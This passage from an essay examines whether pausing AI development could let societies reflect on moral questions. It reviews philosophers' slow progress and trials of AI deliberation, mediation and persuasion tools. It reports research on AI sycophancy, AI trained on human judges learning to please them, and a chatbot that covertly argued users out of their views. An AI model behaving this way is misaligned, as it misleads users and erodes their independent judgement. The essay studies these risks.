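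Chalmers also guesses that, on optimistic assumptions, 10 to 20 percent more philosophers may have held true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809 about the big questions of 1809. If this means percentage points, it is an average of half a point to one point per decade.

Chalmers's explanation is that philosophical arguments rarely force anyone to agree. A philosopher can usually deny one of the premises without giving up much else, whereas a mathematician who rejects an axiom or a chemist who rejects a well-repeated experiment has to give up a great deal. Critics of utilitarianism, for example, may show that it has an ugly implication. Utilitarians can accept the implication or develop a version of the theory that avoids it, and most remain utilitarians. Both sides end up with better theories but are no closer to agreement. If he is right, a longer delay would mostly produce what he calls "sophisticated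 disagreement".

He does think argument works better in two cases. Philosophers are good at ruling out specific claims, which might be enough if a delay is meant to avoid the worst options. They also change their views more on questions where they start without firm commitments, and consciousness in future AI systems may be one of these. In the 2020 survey, 39 percent of respondents accepted that some future systems would be conscious, 27 percent rejected it, and about a third were uncommitted.

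Chalmers allows that philosophers may have reached consensus on some moral questions, such as whether all people are equal, and then stopped counting them as big questions. But he thinks this agreement reflects a convergence across society. If so, philosophers were not ahead of everyone else, and their profession is a poor guide to how quickly a society can improve.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *An Argument for Optimism*, he focuses on *boundary problems*. Each is a set of claims about what it takes for some class of statements to be true, knowable or understood, where every claim is plausible but they can't all be true. He says that topics such as free will and the mind–body problem raise boundary problems, and argues that philosophers have solved problems of this kind before. A name like "the mind–body problem" can cover a series of different puzzles, so philosophers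 may solve one and then argue about its successor under the same name.

Stoljar and Chalmers disagree less than they appear to, because philosophers can solve a particular puzzle and remain divided on the larger question. What a delay could achieve therefore depends on which kind of problem the decision involves. A society deciding whether to create billions of digital minds could use the solution to a narrow puzzle about consciousness, but it would still have to decide how much the minds' welfare counts.

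Derek Parfit gave a different reason for hope at the end of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that belief in God had long held back free moral reasoning, and that large numbers of people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He concluded that it was too early to say whether people would come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. If his date is right, the years between the two surveys covered 18 percent of the subject's history. Ethical theory did not move quickly in those years, although a young subject might be expected to while easy discoveries remain. But the philosophers of 2020 had inherited problems that hardly anyone had noticed before Parfit, including some in population ethics.

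*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) agrees that philosophers have not converged on the big questions, even though their published output has grown over the long term. The announcement of a talk on the same theme, LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd*, proposes looking for progress in small research communities instead of the whole profession. Progress would be easier to find there, but also easier to overstate, because people who reject a community's assumptions tend not to join it.

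### A limited agreement about population ethics

Specialists in population ethics have argued for decades about what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*, and they have deliberately tried to reach agreement. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living.

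The total view implies the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion, and two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of two trillion, so the second world is better on the total view. A critical-level view can avoid this with its threshold, but then adding people whose lives are worth living can make the world worse. Several formal proofs show that no theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion while keeping certain other principles that most people find plausible.

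In Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, 29 philosophers, economists and others, including Ord and MacAskill, agreed on three points:

- A theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
- Other features of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

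They did not agree on whether the conclusion is true, or on any theory or population policy. Their reasons also differed. Some think our intuitions are unreliable about very large numbers, or that we unconsciously imagine ourselves in the happier population. Some accept the conclusion because the proofs leave no better option. Others think the enormous population could never exist, so rival theories may recommend the same thing in every real decision. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the comparison.

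Parfit's case shows that individuals can change their minds on such questions. Zuber and colleagues report that late in his career he called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake", saying that an implausible result is not enough to defeat a strong argument. They add that he might still have rejected their three points.

The statement is a good model of what a delay might realistically produce. People with opposed theories looked for a position they could all sign, and they agreed on which arguments should count. But the signatories had chosen to take part, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rest of the field would have agreed. It also came 37 years after Parfit's book and did not rule out the total view or its main rivals. The 29 signatories would still give a government different answers about whether to create a vast population with barely good lives.

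## Whether AI tools could speed reflection up

Most of the rates given so far come from people who read, argued and voted without AI. If AI tools let people reflect faster, a short delay might achieve more than history suggests. Researchers have tested tools that moderate discussions, draft compromises or question people about their reasons, but most trials lasted minutes or hours.

### Discussion without a human moderator

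An in-person Deliberative Poll needs a trained moderator for every small group. Fishkin's team at Stanford has built a video platform that automatically moderates groups of about ten. It limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have not spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It also polls the group on whether it has covered the arguments for and against each proposal.

In September 2021, 962 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more, and Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants. Participants rated the platform as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators. But the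 trial didn't randomly assign participants to software or a human moderator, so it can't show that the two work equally well.

The researchers followed up a year later, before the 2022 congressional elections. Participants were about 10 points more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress among people who called climate their most important issue, but about 23 points less likely among those who thought it unimportant. Deliberation seems to have tied people's votes more closely to their priorities. The comparison is imperfect because the event may have changed participants' priorities before they stated them.

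Automating moderation would save only a small share of the time deliberation takes. In a group with 13 participants and one human moderator, the moderator supplies one hour in every 14, or 7 percent of the total. Even without human moderators, 20 million people deliberating for 12 hours each would spend 240 million hours. *Habermolt* (2026) makes the same point about AI mediators, which speed up the mediator's work but still require participants to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but it would not by itself change what they think.

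### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to find wording that a divided group can accept, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, it works like this:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
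2. One AI model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predictions as in a ranked-choice election.
4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, which the group ranks again.

In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compare with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators could win a bonus but were not professionals.

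Whether anyone's views moved matters more for a delay. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise this measure by 40 points, so the average gain equals roughly one person changing sides for every five groups. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. However, groups also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The machine's clearest advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator takes minutes.

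Two hundred people chosen to represent the British population then used the system in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit did not change. The researchers surveyed participants only immediately before and after the sessions, so we don't know whether the new agreement lasted. This is a serious gap, because the policy views of participants in Dallas had mostly reverted within ten months.

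Later work has mostly examined what the machine is for. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by members of the team, describes how Americans revised the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and doctors praised the result, but the consultation took 20 years. A faster mediator would shorten only the part of such a process spent finding common ground. Deliberation took up less than a third of the time between the first session and the final vote for abortion in Ireland, and about a tenth for assisted dying in France, so even instant deliberation would have left most of the wait.

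Critics also question the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that designing a discussion to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the system, including the assumptions behind its training data and voting rule. Volpe's objection is strongest on moral questions, where a lone dissenter may be right. But minority opinions received a weight of about 36 percent in the machine's revised statements, while minority members made up 29 percent of the groups on average.

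AI help of this kind doesn't always change much. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups allocated money to charities, and their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested better phrasing during heated political chats. The assistant improved the conversations but didn't change people's policy positions.

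### A chatbot that asks questions

The trial most relevant to speed used a chatbot that questioned people and avoided giving them conclusions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*) recruited 1,173 Americans to discuss facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or funding for public broadcasting. Before joining a three-person text discussion, some spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

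During those seven minutes, 30 percent of the chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 percent of the control group. The control group then changed its ratings more during the discussion. By the end, the average change on a seven-point scale was 0.73 for chatbot users and 0.79 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot led people to change their minds a few minutes earlier but didn't produce more changes overall.

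Reflecting with the chatbot did seem to improve the discussions. About 62 percent of the groups that had used it scored higher on debate quality than the median control group, and the benefit was mostly in groups whose members disagreed. The same AI model guided the reflection and scored the transcripts, although the researchers checked a sample by hand and compared the scores with another model's. People who wrote alone became slightly more extreme than the control group, so reflecting alone may be worse than doing nothing.

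In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that deliberation is "inherently slow" because people need time to understand other perspectives and revise their beliefs. They think AI should make information easier to reach but should not try to shorten the thinking. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, though a half-hour session can't show what months of guided reflection would do.

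### Consultations with thousands of people

Other tools collect views from far more people than could hold a discussion together. *Computing Consensus* examines Polis, an open-source platform where participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and software groups those who vote alike. The French organisation Make.org uses AI to help people contribute to its consultations, but *Eighteen months in, Democratic Commons charts a path for bias-aware AI* explains that the AI is allowed to ask only neutral follow-up questions. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that they shared several assumptions they had rarely stated.

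These tools make it cheaper to find out what many people think, but organisers would have to question the same people again to learn whether taking part changes anyone's mind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* says that such tools only modestly widen the range of people who take part.

Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries under-represent minority views and depend on the order in which contributions arrive. Under-representing minority views is a particular problem for moral reflection because new moral ideas usually begin with very few people. In a consultation of 10,000 people, the twelve founders of the British campaign against the slave trade would have been 0.12 percent of contributors, and a summary could easily have left them out.

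### Persuasion is faster than reflection

AI can already change opinions quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, in which AI models or human persuaders tried to win them over to positions on British policy. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI moved it.

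| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's lead seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false. This kind of persuasion works about as well with false claims as with true ones, so it is a poor way to improve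 people's values.

Most of the change also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert persuasion with open persuasion. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some voters, it argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but the researchers measured that effect immediately afterwards. If it faded as much as the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues'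 study, about 3 points would remain after ten months.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, because it mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to influence never saw the subject come up. Even those who saw the argument changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a brief aside is easy to ignore.

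The experiment also shows why fast opinion change is poor evidence of reflection. The chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents each have the open conversation, and 21 people on each side switch. Forty-two people have changed their minds, yet support is still 50 percent, and nobody has reason to think the new supporters are wiser than the old ones. To count such changes as reflection, researchers would have to show at least that people had heard accurate arguments from both sides and still held the new view months later.

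### Whether AI can do moral philosophy

AI systems proved major open theorems in 2026, which raises the hope of similar progress in ethics, but ethical answers are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. No program can check whether a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a small happy one. Developers can also train a system by rewarding it each time a proof passes the check. In ethics they have to rely on human judges, and a system may learn to please the judges instead of being right.

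People find AI's moral advice convincing. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Given the persuasion experiments, these ratings are weak evidence that the advice was right.

Some parts of moral philosophy can be checked, including the proofs in population ethics that certain attractive principles conflict. AI could probably find many more such conflicts quickly. If it proved that five principles can't all be true, philosophers could accept the proof the same day. But they would still have to decide which principle to give up, a question they have been stuck on for decades.

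Wei Dai, who fears that a long reflection could go astray, set out a related worry in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard.
2. Developers could answer them in advance and build the answers into AI. They could instead work out how philosophical reasoning works and build that in, or have AI learn it from humans.
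3. Failing that, humanity could stop technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and use the time to reflect. Or AI could keep its users safe and in control until enough of them had found the answers.
4. Competition, poor coordination and people's own weaknesses make each of these routes hard to complete.
5. The future could therefore go badly even if AI does what its makers intend.

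Dai has also warned that AI may speed up technology more than wisdom. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast and philosophy twice as fast, each year would bring ten years' worth of new decisions and two years' worth of thought about them.

The usual reply is that AI doesn't need to solve philosophy as long as people stay in charge and can solve it later, a possibility Dai includes in the third step. The new persuasion results make this plan look less safe, because people who talk to AI every day may stay in charge but hold views that aren't their own.

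A bolder reply, from Bentham's Bulldog, is to let AI decide once it has passed a test, but it is hard to say what the test should be. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggest comparing AI's influence with that of Deliberative Polls. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, mostly about policy proposals that earlier polls had covered. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank only in the polls. The researchers suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Their test also shows only whether AI influences people as a fair discussion would, and fair discussions can reach wrong conclusions.

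Defenders can fairly reply that people learn from human philosophers, who have no proof checker either. But human advisers make different mistakes from one another, so others have a chance to notice them. Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models, from six companies, shifted opinion in very similar ways, so advice from many chatbots might amount to one opinion repeated many times. Moorhouse and MacAskill pointed out the opposite problem with personalised advisers, which is that people could choose ones that share their outlook.

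### Which AI to halt

A delay could stop all AI development, and perhaps restrict chatbots already in use, or it could stop only the building of more powerful systems. This choice affects how well people could reflect during the delay.

The case for the broader halt is that the same models can be used for reflection or persuasion. A government or company could switch between the two by changing a prompt, and people would have trouble telling which they were using. If a delay is meant to let societies find out what they value, there is a good argument for excluding systems that can move opinion by 21 points in one conversation. A broader halt would also make it harder for companies to improve their systems while claiming only to maintain them. Its main drawback is that it would stop work on better tools for reflection and leave people with methods that have taken decades.

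The narrower halt would keep present tools in use, and the trials suggest that these are already good enough for much of the work. The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, and the specially trained version did better than a much newer model given only instructions. Li and colleagues used an open-source model small enough for many organisations to run themselves. Better moderation and mediation seem to depend more on careful design and people's time than on more powerful AI, so a ban on stronger systems would do little to hold them back.

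Even if the tools stay available, people may not use them to reflect. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic which found that only about 6 percent of Americans' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Someone would have to organise the use of these tools for reflection, as with any other form of deliberation.

The choice between the two kinds of halt depends heavily on the danger of a shared mistake. Suppose people gain one unit of moral understanding a year alone and two with AI tools, but there is a 20 percent chance that the tools lead everyone into the same error instead. Over ten years, people would gain 10 units without the tools. With them, the expected gain would be 16 units minus a fifth of the loss from the error. The tools would be worth using unless that loss exceeded 30 units, three times what people would have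 gained alone. Nobody knows the real numbers, and no trial has shown that AI tools can double the rate of reflection. For short delays with several competing tools and regular independent checks, the narrower halt looks better to anyone who thinks such an error would be discovered in time.

People who expect AI to become good at philosophy have a reason to want the halt later. If they are right, stopping now would leave people with tools that can run a discussion but can't reliably judge an argument. But waiting means building the more powerful systems that the delay was supposed to hold back, and then stopping when companies and governments have even more to lose. The case for waiting also depends on people recognising good moral philosophy when an AI produces it. They would need that ability more than any other, and it would be the hardest one to test.
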